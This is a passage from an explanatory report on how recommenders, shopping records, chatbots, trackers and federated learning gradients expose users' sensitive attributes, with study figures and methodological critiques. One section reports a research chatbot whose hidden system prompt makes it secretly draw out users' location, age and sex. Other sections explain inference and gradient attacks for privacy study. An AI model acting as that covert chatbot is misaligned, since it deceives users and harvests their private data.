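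An important limit of the experiment was that it could only use questions about films people had already rated, because the data contained no other answers. About half of the MovieLens users had rated fewer than 100 of some 3,000 films. On a live service the host could ask about any film, but many new users would not have seen the most revealing ones, so it would probably need more than ten questions to get ten ratings. I would treat the ten-question result as evidence that the attack works, not as an estimate of how many questions it takes.

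### Facebook likes

The best-known study in this field analyzed Facebook "likes" rather than ratings. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published it in 2013, using the likes of some 58,000 users who had also supplied facts about themselves. A like is a single click on a page about, say, a band, a book or a sport.

According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers made a table with a column for each of about 55,000 likes and entered a 1 wherever a person had clicked. They then used singular value decomposition, which is closely related to matrix factorization, to compress the table to 100 numbers per person, and predicted personal characteristics from those numbers. The numbers serve roughly the same purpose as a recommender's embedding of a user, and a service that runs on likes or clicks would produce something similar in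 its normal operation.

The AUC was 0.93 for gender and 0.73 for smoking. Later papers often report such figures as the percentage of people classified correctly. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for example, reports that likes predicted sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases", and *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes* writes of 85–95% accuracy for a range of traits. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks people, not how often it labels them correctly. The difference is serious for sexuality because gay people are a minority, so a classifier can rank people well and still be wrong about most of those it labels gay.

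Likes predicted personality less accurately. The correlation between predicted and measured traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, and *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people.

The study also covers politics, for which the television survey is otherwise the main evidence from ratings. Likes seem to have predicted politics somewhat better than the survey's ratings did (0.74 to 0.78), which is unsurprising because people can like a party or a politician directly. Newer studies of political inference tend to use text. For example, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested language models on forum posts, including posts that were not about politics.

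### Playlists

Music services hold a similar record of taste, and some of it is public. In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) simulated an outside observer who sees only the playlists that Spotify users share. Their data covered 739 users, with about 14 playlists each, and the users' answers to questions about themselves. The researchers described each playlist with 111 numbers, such as average tempo and the popularity of the artists, and trained several kinds of classifier. The most elaborate classifier also linked playlists that had songs in common.

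They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of people placed in a group who belong there with the share of the group's members the classifier finds. They averaged F1 over the groups, so a small group counted as much as a large one. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Habit | Random classifier | Best result | Most elaborate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
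| Smoking | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Sport | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

All three habits could be inferred to some extent from playlists, but the guesses were far from reliable, and the elaborate classifier hardly helped. For drinking, an ordinary decision tree scored 0.58. For smoking, the best method looked for the most similar playlists in the training data. Cecconello and colleagues suggest that simpler models may already capture most of the available information on some of these tasks. With only 739 users, it is hard to tell whether accuracy is limited by the music or by the sample size.

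The paper lists sexual orientation, political preference and mental health among the things an attacker might want to infer, but its dataset covers only demographics, habits and personality. It therefore provides no experimental evidence that playlists expose mental health.

### Shopping

The strongest recent evidence comes from purchases. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) used the Amazon histories of 4,248 Americans who had agreed to share them and answered a survey. The median customer had made 291 purchases.

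To keep the method simple, the researchers sorted the products into 1,619 categories and recorded only whether a person had ever bought anything in each one, ignoring quantities, prices and dates. They trained a classifier for each attribute on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

The survey questions about health and habits covered everyone in the household and anyone who shared the account, so a customer whose husband smoked counted as a smoker. Berke and colleagues therefore also reported results for test customers who lived alone and did not share their account. There were 898 such people in the whole sample.

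| Attribute | AUC, all test customers | AUC, customers who live and shop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Being 55 or older | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Being Black | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Smoking cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Drinking alcohol regularly | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Smoking marijuana | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The figures for gender and smoking are close to those from Facebook likes twelve years earlier, although the data is quite different. With only 15% of the categories, picked at random, Berke and colleagues could already infer gender with an AUC above 0.8. For race, diabetes and being over 55, accuracy was still rising when they had used all the categories. Amazon has data on the exact products and on far more customers, so it could presumably do better.

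Some purchases reveal an attribute almost directly. Customers who bought a container for used needles had more than seven times the odds of reporting diabetes. Those who bought ashtrays or cigarette cases had more than twelve times the odds of smoking, and those who bought rolling papers had more than thirty times the odds of using marijuana. For race, many purchases each contributed a little to the prediction. Buying pickles, for instance, made it more likely that a customer was white.

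Berke and colleagues first restricted the data to books, then added shoes, groceries from Whole Foods and finally everything else. Books alone predicted demographic attributes to some degree, but the other products were important for predicting health and habits. This suggests that a recommender that knows only someone's taste in books and films can guess their age or gender much more easily than their illnesses.

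### How much researchers have measured for health

There is very little evidence that ratings reveal illness. MovieLens, Flixster and the television survey contain no information about illness, so the studies that used them could not test this. The 40% chance that Ana's film service gave her was an invented figure, and these studies don't show that film ratings could support one like it. The existing evidence on health comes from likes, playlists and purchases, and most of it concerns habits such as smoking and drinking.

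Diabetes is the main exception, but the figure of 0.82 is uncertain. Berke and colleagues mention it in their abstract, as an AUC of over 0.8. Only 61 of the 898 people who lived and shopped alone had diabetes, and the test set was a fifth of the sample, so the result rests on about a dozen people with the disease. By the usual approximation, the margin of error on such an AUC is about 0.15 in either direction. Berke and colleagues attribute the improvement over 0.61 to cleaner answers, which is plausible, since one person's purchases reveal little about a relative's blood sugar. But limiting the sample to people who lived and shopped alone made the predictions for marijuana worse. The safest reading is that purchases reveal something about diabetes, but nobody yet knows how much.

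Medical researchers have tested whether shopping data can help find cancer early. The early symptoms of ovarian cancer resemble indigestion, and many women treat them with medicine from a shop before they see a doctor. *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* (Brewer, Hirst and colleagues, 2023) compared the loyalty-card records of British women who had agreed to take part, 153 with the disease and others of similar age without it. The women with cancer began buying more pain and indigestion remedies about eight months before diagnosis.

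The shopping record was a weak classifier, though. Among women who had bought any indigestion remedy, purchases of these remedies separated the patients from the others with an AUC that peaked at 0.65 (plausible range 0.57 to 0.73), 13 months before diagnosis. More than a third of these women had ovarian cancer. The disease is far rarer in the general population, so nearly everyone a shop flagged on this evidence would have indigestion but not cancer.

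In *Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues (2026) describe a larger study that is recruiting until January 2028. They plan to compare 1,450 patients who have one of ten cancers with 1,450 people who have none, using up to six years of purchases from the retailers Boots and Tesco. They want to find a threshold at which a shop could advise a customer to see a doctor. If the threshold works, a retailer could use the same calculation for marketing, without the consent that the participants gave.

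Other health research with loyalty cards mostly studies groups of people. *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance* describes work that aims to track diet and the use of alcohol, tobacco and over-the-counter medicines across a population. Even simple links between purchases and a person need checking. *Overcoming biases of individual level shopping history data in health research* asks whether customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy say they are pregnant, and argues that researchers should settle such questions before relying on the data.

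To infer illnesses from purchases, a host would need a group of customers whose diagnoses it knows. Berke and colleagues had to recruit patients to get such a group, but Amazon owns an online pharmacy, PillPack, and a chain of clinics, One Medical. The researchers explain that American health privacy rules keep those medical records from the rest of the business, but do not stop Amazon from using purchase data to help decide whom to offer medical services. They have no evidence that Amazon does this.

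## What conversations tell the host of a language model

A chatbot company can infer sensitive attributes of its users by asking a language model a question, without first finding customers whose diagnoses or opinions it knows. The model has already learned many connections between words and kinds of people from its training text, in which huge numbers of people mention their town, job or age while writing about something else.

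*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns, without anyone having to collect comments by known Melbourne residents first.

The paper *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives the attack in a general form, which simplifies to:

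guesses = M(prefix + text + suffix)

M is the language model. The prefix and suffix are fixed instructions, such as to estimate the writer's age, sex and home town. The attacker words them to get as many attributes right as possible across all users. Unlike with the classifier for film ratings, the attacker needs no examples from people who have disclosed the attribute.

Staab and colleagues also measured how much accuracy an attacker loses without labelled data. They trained a separate classifier for each of five attributes on about 100,000 census records from 2018, all of New York residents born outside the United States. GPT-4 was given no labelled examples, only some of the other facts in each record. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common answer on all five attributes. It nearly matched the trained classifiers on place of birth, income and sex, but trailed them by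 more on race and education.

### Reddit comments

The main experiment in the same paper was the first large measurement of what language models can infer from ordinary writing. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, from forums where people were likely to reveal something personal. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and noting what they could tell about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Then they gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses per attribute.

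GPT-4 was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. The human readers had seen the names of the forums and could use search engines, while the models had only the text. Larger models were more accurate, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%.

The 85.5% applies only to attributes that the readers could work out with reasonable certainty. There were 1,066 of these, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people with eight attributes each. The readers' conclusions also served as the correct answers, since nobody asked the Reddit users. If GPT-4 and a human reader made the same wrong assumption, it counted as a success.

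Accuracy on each attribute has to be compared with a different baseline. GPT-4 got 86% of locations right, which is impressive because the answer could be almost anywhere in the world. It got 98% right for sex, but that would mean little if nearly all the users in question were men. A second test is more informative because half the people in it were women. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 tweets from each of 1,900 authors whose sex was on record, and it was right about 1,715 of them, or 90%. The best entry in a 2018 competition, which had learned from 3,000 labelled authors, scored 82% on a different sample from the same source. GPT-4 closed about four fifths of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, and the older classifier closed a little under two thirds. Film ratings would close less than a third in MovieLens.

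The eight attributes in the Reddit test don't include health, politics, religion or sexuality, so the test is better evidence about inferring where someone lives than about inferring what illness they have.

A person with a search engine has always been able to infer one target's sensitive attributes. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 did this 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost.

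Removing obvious clues only partly protected users. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanks out places, names, dates, ages and amounts of money. GPT-4 still identified location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%, after the tool had removed every place name it could detect. Slang and local customs are enough for many guesses. Across the five attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases, where people more or less state the fact, and only from 78% to 64% on cases of medium difficulty. The paper also reports a very small drop for the hardest cases, but that comparison covers only 13 answers, and the drop amounts to one answer.

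### A chatbot that steers the conversation

A malicious host can also choose its questions, just as Bhagat and colleagues' recommender chose which films to ask users to rate. The host of a chatbot writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user never sees. Staab and colleagues wrote a system prompt that gave the chatbot a public task, to be an engaging conversation partner, and a hidden task, to find out where the user lives and their age and sex. Before each reply, the chatbot made private notes on what it had inferred and how to learn more.

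To avoid deceiving real people, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play the users as well, with invented profiles and instructions not to reveal their location, age or sex. In 224 conversations, the chatbot inferred location correctly 60% of the time, age 50% and sex 68%. Its accuracy was far above any baseline for location, but not far above chance for sex. It is unknown whether real users would be more or less careful than simulated ones.

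### Newer models

GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, and since accuracy rose with model size, current models probably do better. The Reddit test can measure little of that improvement. When two of the human readers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on about 90% of the answers, and GPT-4 already scored 93% on those answers. A better model would improve mainly on clues that the readers missed, which the test cannot score.

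The ability also extends to images. In April 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini could often identify where a photo was taken, even if it showed a dimly lit bar or a random street corner. *Position* (2025) recounts the episode and argues that privacy research concentrates too much on memorised training data. By its count, only 5.8% of published work studies indirect inference of this kind. Much of that work deals with older problems, such as inferring attributes from embeddings.

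Recent work studies settings closer to the way people use assistants. In *InferPriv* (2026), an attacking model sees a single outgoing message, with no stored memories or list of candidates, and must name up to three private facts about the person who wrote it. If the message asks for a particular meal, the attacker must name the private fact behind the request, not the request itself. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that evidence can also build up over repeated chats. If a woman asks a chatbot about flats without stairs in March, constant tiredness in April and neurologists in Leeds in June, each question is ordinary, but together they suggest an illness and a city.

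*Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short pieces of text, and they did only slightly better than chance. Software may do better. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) reports that researchers there assembled nearly 250,000 real queries, with more than 150,000 phrases marked as private, to train small models that could warn users before they send a prompt. The host does not need to re-identify users because, as Shaojie Tang, one of the researchers, says in the same article, chatbots differ from Reddit in that people use them through accounts that connect each prompt to a real person.

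### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT keeps notes on its users, called memories, and uses them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected these memories for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an ACM Web Conference paper. They recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The users requested their own data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated it. The files contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

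Dash and colleagues found no sign that users had asked for 96% of the entries to be saved. They searched the messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found only 84 requests. The search may have missed some, because the example phrases in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if it missed nine out of ten requests, most entries would still have been saved without one.

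Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sort the entries. It classified 28% of them as containing personal data under the GDPR. The share that legally qualifies is probably much higher, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and every memory belongs to an account. About 7% of the entries contained data from the GDPR's special categories, most often health, and 35% of the participants had at least one entry about their health.

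OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT does not store sensitive data on its own initiative, but the counts indicate that it did. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, and the search found only 84 requests of any kind, so at least 60 or so of the sensitive entries were stored without a detected request. The margin of error is considerable, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels for personal data only 74% of the time.

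Psychological insights appeared in 52% of the entries, which is less alarming than it sounds because the category covers any reference to what a person feels, wants, intends or believes. Nearly three quarters of these entries record a desire, which includes preferences and goals. Some entries are intimate, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, while others are about as revealing as a film rating.

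Given a user's whole history, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased what the person had written, 14% followed from it logically, and 9% had weak support or none. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. A film service has to infer Ana's illness, but a chatbot's host can often read about it directly, because people mention their illnesses when they ask for advice.

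Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were few and lived mainly in Europe and the United States, and that the labels came from an imperfect model. The study also counted only saved memories, but since April 2025 ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. In June 2026 OpenAI began to introduce a system that updates memories automatically from a person's chats, the technology site Thurrott reported in *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. Under such a system, it matters much less whether the user asked for an entry. Users can now see more of what ChatGPT has stored, on a summary page that sorts it under headings such as work, hobbies and travel and lets them correct it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

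According to OpenAI's help pages, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. A user who wants a fact removed must also look for it in the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which a worried parent or a student could also ask. In a test on about 36 questions, nearly all the rewritten versions revealed less about the person, and the answers were about as useful. But the questions still come from the same account, and a host that receives a dozen about quitting cannabis in a month can infer that the user probably smokes it.

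### Language models inside recommenders

Some recommenders prompt a language model with a list of films a user has liked and ask whether she would enjoy another. If the service rents the model from another company, that company receives the list in readable form. It could then ask the model other things about her, such as whether she is religious. Leaving out her name hides whose list it is, but the company still receives the list.

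Other services use a language model only to turn item descriptions into embeddings, which then feed an ordinary recommender. An attacker who obtains the embeddings can often reconstruct the text. *PGPO* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes disguising the descriptions before they reach the model by replacing each descriptive term with a different one. The method tries to preserve the similarities between terms.

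If three films are labeled "space western", "galactic frontier" and "country house romance", PGPO might change the labels to "deep-sea heist", "submarine robbery" and "mountain village comedy". The first two are still similar to each other and different from the third, so the recommender can still suggest one to people who liked the other. But nobody can tell from the new labels what the films are about.

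A language model learns such replacements by trying out candidates and receiving a reward for each. The reward is higher when the new term is far from the old one, when the order of similarities among neighbouring terms stays the same, and when the new term still fits its category. Lin and colleagues start with the terms that most influence the others, then move on to the rest of the vocabulary.

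In tests on film ratings from MovieLens and book ratings from Amazon, with about 6,000 users each, PGPO gave the best recommendations when all the disguises were equally far from the original text. It requires extra training by the service, and a trade-off remains because moving the terms further away improves privacy but distorts the similarities.

A more basic limit is that PGPO protects only the descriptions of items, while the service keeps the ratings. Even an outsider who obtained the disguised catalogue and people's ratings could still infer their gender if some of them had disclosed it. Attacks on ratings depend on which people liked the same items, and a recommender has to preserve that information to work. PGPO therefore removes a language model's advantage over older attackers but does not prevent the older attack.

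### Where the encryption ends

The padlock symbol in a browser means that nobody between the user's computer and the server can read the traffic, but the server decrypts every message. According to *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), the host then combines the prompt with its own instructions, the earlier conversation and any memories, and passes all of it to the model. The host must be able to read a prompt to answer it, unless it computes on encrypted prompts.

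More than one company may read a user's conversation. Services such as OpenRouter offer models from many developers through a single interface. They can forward each question to the developer's own servers, and one company's privacy promise does not bind the other.

### Trackers on chatbot pages

Trackers are small programs from advertising and analytics companies. They can also read conversations without breaking the encryption, because they run inside the web page, where the text is already readable. They send what they collect to those companies' servers. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. They opened accounts, asked harmless and sensitive questions, and searched the outgoing traffic for the words they had typed.

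| What the site sent to trackers | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17) |
|---|---|---|
| The title of the conversation | 13 | 8 |
| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 |
| The title or the exact words, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

Most of this seems to be an unintended result of how the sites are designed. Trackers routinely record page titles, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shoe shop's site. A chatbot site gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the question. On all nine sites where Bekos and colleagues traced the mechanism, returning to an earlier conversation sent its title to a tracker. You.com put the whole question into the page's web address, which trackers also collect. Microsoft's Clarity, which records visits so that the site's owner can replay them, could read the text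 box before the chatbot had given the conversation a title.

Some sites scrambled the email address into a fixed code, or hash, before sending it. This hides little from a company that already has the address, because it can compute the same hash and compare. One legal chatbot, AI Lawyer, sent the conversation title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. A health chatbot passed on a sentence about feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping.

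Jazlan and colleagues found fewer leaks of readable text on 20 popular chatbots, probably because they asked only one question, "pregnancy test near me", and never returned to an earlier conversation. Seventeen of the sites shared information with at least one outside company, but most sent only a web address or an identifier. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Clarity. Private chat modes reduced the tracking substantially. Gemini contacted no outside company, though it sent page titles to Google Analytics, which Google also owns.

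Bekos and colleagues accepted all tracking, connected from the eastern United States and used free accounts on websites, so the results may not hold for phone apps or for Europe. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that collected conversation titles, and TheLawGPT fixed its settings after a warning. Neither study shows what the recipients did with the text. If they received a title such as "Managing Anxiety Without Medication" with an email address, they would need little inference to link a person to anxiety.

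Advertising gives hosts a reason to infer more about their users. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot have recently begun to show advertisements, and the advertisements a user sees can reveal what the host has inferred about that user.

### When the chats change hands

On Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, the title of a conversation reveals which character the user chose. Bekos and colleagues found that Meta received these titles and Google received users' email addresses. A few months later, the whole archive was for sale.

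Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court must still approve the sale. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, confirms that the buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

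A buyer can analyse old conversations with new tools. The Reddit comments in the 2023 test were between seven and eleven years old when GPT-4 analysed them, and their writers could not have taken such analysis into account. Anyone who confided in a chatbot in 2023 would be in the same position if a later owner of the transcript analysed it with a model from 2030.

Even the exception for minors depends partly on inference. Some children give a false age when they sign up, so the company would have to infer their age from other evidence to leave their chats out of the sale.

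## What gradients tell the server when ratings stay on the device

The buyer of Character.AI will receive its users' conversations because the company stored them on its own servers. Federated recommenders try to avoid this problem by leaving ratings on users' phones and computers, so the host never has an archive to sell. Researchers have published designs since 2019, but Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr (2025) reported no real-world deployment in *RAIFLE*. Privacy tests of these systems therefore use research datasets.

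### One round of training

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, describe a basic design. The server stores a list of numbers, v, for each film. Ana's device stores her own list, u, and her ratings, r. A round of training has five steps:

1. The device downloads the films' lists.
2. For each film Ana has rated, it calculates the error, r − u·v.
3. It uses the errors to adjust u, which stays on the device.
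4. It calculates a correction to the list of each film she has rated and uploads the corrections.
5. The server applies the corrections from all users, and the next round starts from the new lists.

The device also works out Ana's recommendations, and the server never receives u or r.

The weak point is step 4. Training tries to shrink the squared error, (r − u·v)². Calculus shows that the quickest way to do this by changing v is to move it in the direction

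G = u(r − u·v)

The exact derivative also contains a factor of 2, which the step size can absorb. The part in brackets is the error, a single number, so for each film Ana has rated, the device uploads her private list multiplied by that film's error.

### Reading the ratings

Only rated films produce corrections, so the films with non-zero gradients are the ones Ana has rated. The server will miss a rated film only if its predicted rating was exactly right.

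The server can also use the formula to work out how she rated them. Suppose her list is (1, 2). Film A's list is (0.5, 0.5), and she gave it 4 stars. Film B's list is (1, 0), and she gave it 2. The device predicts 1.5 stars for A, so the error is 2.5 and the gradient is (2.5, 5). It predicts 1 star for B, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2).

The server sees only the two gradients and the film lists, which it sent out itself. In both gradients the second number is twice the first, so Ana's list must be s × (1, 2) for some unknown scale s. The errors must then be 2.5/s for film A and 1/s for film B. Adding the predictions gives her ratings:

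- Film A: 2.5/s + 1.5s
- Film B: 1/s + s

If ratings are whole stars from 1 to 5, only a few values of s are possible. It can't be negative, because both ratings would then be negative. If s is positive, film B's rating is at least 2, and the table lists every s that makes it a whole number up to 5.

| s | Film B | Film A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5 | 12.3 |
| 0.27 | 4 | 9.7 |
| 0.38 | 3 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
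| 2.62 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 3.73 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 4.79 | 5 | 7.7 |

Only s = 1 gives a possible rating for film A, so the server can work out that Ana gave the films 4 and 2 stars. It also has her private list. Two films won't always be enough to determine s, but most users rate many more.

### Fixing the scale with a second round

This trick fails if a service records something like minutes watched, because there are no whole numbers to check against. Chai and colleagues showed that the server can instead find the scale from a second round. It knows how the device adjusts u in step 3, because the agreed procedure uses the ordinary matrix factorization update, which adds step size × error × v to u for each film.

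Take a step size of 0.4. Film A contributes 2.5 × (0.5, 0.5) and film B contributes 1 × (1, 0), which add up to (2.25, 1.25). Ana's list therefore moves by (0.9, 0.5), from (1, 2) to (1.9, 2.5). The server knows the errors only as 2.5/s and 1/s, so for the server her new list is

s × (1, 2) + (0.9, 0.5)/s

Suppose other users' corrections have meanwhile changed film A's list to (0.5, 0.42). Ana's device now predicts 2 stars for it, so the error is 2 and the gradient is (3.8, 5). The first number is 0.76 times the second, and the same must be true of her new list:

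s + 0.9/s = 0.76 × (2s + 0.5/s)

This simplifies to s² = 1. The server has recovered Ana's ratings without assuming anything about stars, except that they aren't negative.

The general proof relies on Ana's rating of a film being the same in both rounds. Each round gives a formula for that rating, and setting the two equal leaves one unknown, which a computer can find numerically. Chai and colleagues don't prove that the solution is unique, but each film she has rated gives another equation for the same unknown, so wrong solutions should be easy to rule out.

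The proof assumes that the server sees each user's gradients separately and that the device takes one step per round. It leaves out the penalty that keeps the numbers small, but the server sets that penalty and could allow for it. Picking different users each round also makes little difference, because Ana's list doesn't change while her device sits out and the server can wait until she takes part again. Chai and colleagues responded to the leak by encrypting the gradients.

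### Fake items

A response that uses fewer resources is for the device to upload gradients for some films that Ana hasn't rated. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called FedRec, in which the device invents ratings for these films. In early rounds it uses the user's average rating, and later it uses the model's predictions.

Ana's device gives film C, which she never rated, her average of 3 stars. If film C has the list (0, 1), her device predicts 2 stars, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2). The server can then work out ratings of 4, 2 and 3 for the three films. It can't tell that she never rated film C, but it still learns her real ratings of the other two. Sun and colleagues also point out that fake items do not alter the gradients of the real ones. With this method, the server could even spot the fake ratings, because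 most people's averages aren't whole numbers. If Ana's were 3.4, every fake film would appear to have 3.4 stars.

The fake ratings also make the recommendations worse. Mi and colleagues note that too many fake items slow the system down, while too few leave the user's preferences exposed. A later version, FedRec++, has some users' devices collect the fake gradients from the others and report the total, so the server can subtract it. This restores the accuracy, but a collecting device that colluded with the server could reveal which of Ana's film ratings were fake.

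*Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026) proposes that devices split their gradients into random fragments and swap some of them before uploading. The uploads still add up to the correct total, but no single upload reveals what one person rated, as long as the other devices don't pass their fragments to the server.

### Finding out what someone watched

Many services learn from clicks or viewing instead of stars. The device marks each film Ana watched as 1 and, for contrast, adds a random sample of unwatched films marked 0. It typically adds four for each film she watched, so training already includes fake items.

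With plain matrix factorization, sending gradients instead of ratings hides very little. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the error is positive for every film Ana watched and negative for every film she didn't. A watched film with a prediction of 0.6 produces the gradient (0.4, 0.8), and an unwatched one with a prediction of 0.3 produces (−0.3, −0.6). The gradients therefore form two groups pointing in opposite directions, and the smaller group contains the films she watched.

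Newer systems blur this pattern because they use neural networks and the device makes many passes over its data before it uploads anything. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that a curious server could use on such a system. The server lists the films whose numbers changed and guesses at random which fifth of them Ana watched. It trains its own copy of the recommender on that guess, then compares each film's numbers in the copy with the ones her device uploaded. Where they are close, the guess was probably right, so the server keeps its guesses for the closest 20% of films, guesses the rest again and repeats the process. A random guess works as a start because it is right for about 68% of the films, mostly ones she didn't watch.

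Yuan and colleagues tested this attack on film ratings, computer games and phone products, with two recommenders. Its F1 score was between 0.39 and 0.67, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. People with few interactions were the most exposed.

The paper also reports accuracy above 90%, but that figure comes from a preliminary test in which the server already knew all of a user's other interactions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure as if it were the accuracy of the attack.

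*FedCRF* (2026) found much less leakage in another federated recommender. Its attacker intercepted the uploaded item lists and looked for items whose lists were similar, assuming that the same person had used both. The F1 was very low, which is reassuring about this attack but doesn't show how the system would fare against a server that trains its own copy.

### Adding noise on the device

Before uploading its corrections, a device can add random numbers to them, a method called local differential privacy. Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects the attack and the recommendations. To test the recommendations, they set aside one item per person and counted how often it appeared in the top ten suggestions. Fed-NCF uses a neural network to combine the user's list with the film's, and Fed-LightGCN also blends the user's list with those of items the user has interacted with.

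| System and data | Noise level | F1 of the attack | Item in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, films | none | 0.59 | 37% |
| Fed-NCF, films | 0.01 | 0.40 | 30% |
| Fed-NCF, films | 0.1 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Fed-LightGCN, games | none | 0.60 | 69% |
| Fed-LightGCN, games | 0.01 | 0.34 | 69% |
| Fed-LightGCN, games | 0.1 | 0.22 | 51% |

Adding enough noise to bring the attack close to guessing made Fed-NCF lose more than half of its correct suggestions. With Fed-LightGCN, a moderate amount of noise nearly halved the attack's F1 with almost no loss in recommendation quality, but the F1 was still well above 0.20. He and colleagues also describe a newer attack, CiCo-MIA, which builds its copy of the recommender from several users' data. It keeps about 30% of its performance when devices add noise.

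Yuan and colleagues prefer to penalize large changes the device makes to the film lists, so that more of the learning happens in Ana's private list. This worked very well for Fed-NCF on films, where the attack's F1 was 0.21 and the recommendations got no worse. But their figures don't support their claim that the penalty reduces the attack to guessing in all cases. For Fed-NCF on phone products, the F1 never fell below 0.31. For Fed-LightGCN on games, it fell to 0.22 only when the share of correct suggestions dropped from 69% to 55%.

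### Attribute inference

Once the server has Ana's ratings or her list, it can apply the same classifiers as a host that collected ratings openly. It can also infer attributes directly from the uploads.

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022) tests whether a server can infer users' gender and age from the models their devices return, using two versions of the MovieLens dataset. The server subtracts the model it sent to a user from the one her device returned, which shows how her data changed it. It trains a classifier on these changes for the 10% of users whose gender and age it knows, then applies it to the others. The F1 score was 0.68 for gender on both versions, and about 0.52 for age, which was split into three groups.

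The server can attack each of the model's three parts separately. The user component, which turns information about the person into an embedding, leaked the most. The first layer of the neural network that scores the films leaked more than the last. The paper is inconsistent about the films' lists, ranking them second in one place and giving them the least protection in another.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang and colleagues fed each user's gender, age and occupation into the model, so the attack may partly recover facts the user entered instead of inferring them from films. They also compared the attack only with random guessing. If their F1 is the version that equals accuracy, always guessing "man" would have scored 0.71 on the larger dataset and beaten the attack.

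A test in *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack* (Hu and Song, 2024) has the same problem. Attacks on two federated recommenders scored 0.69 and 0.75 on gender, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. If the data had the usual MovieLens proportion of men, only the second attack would beat always guessing "man", and only slightly.

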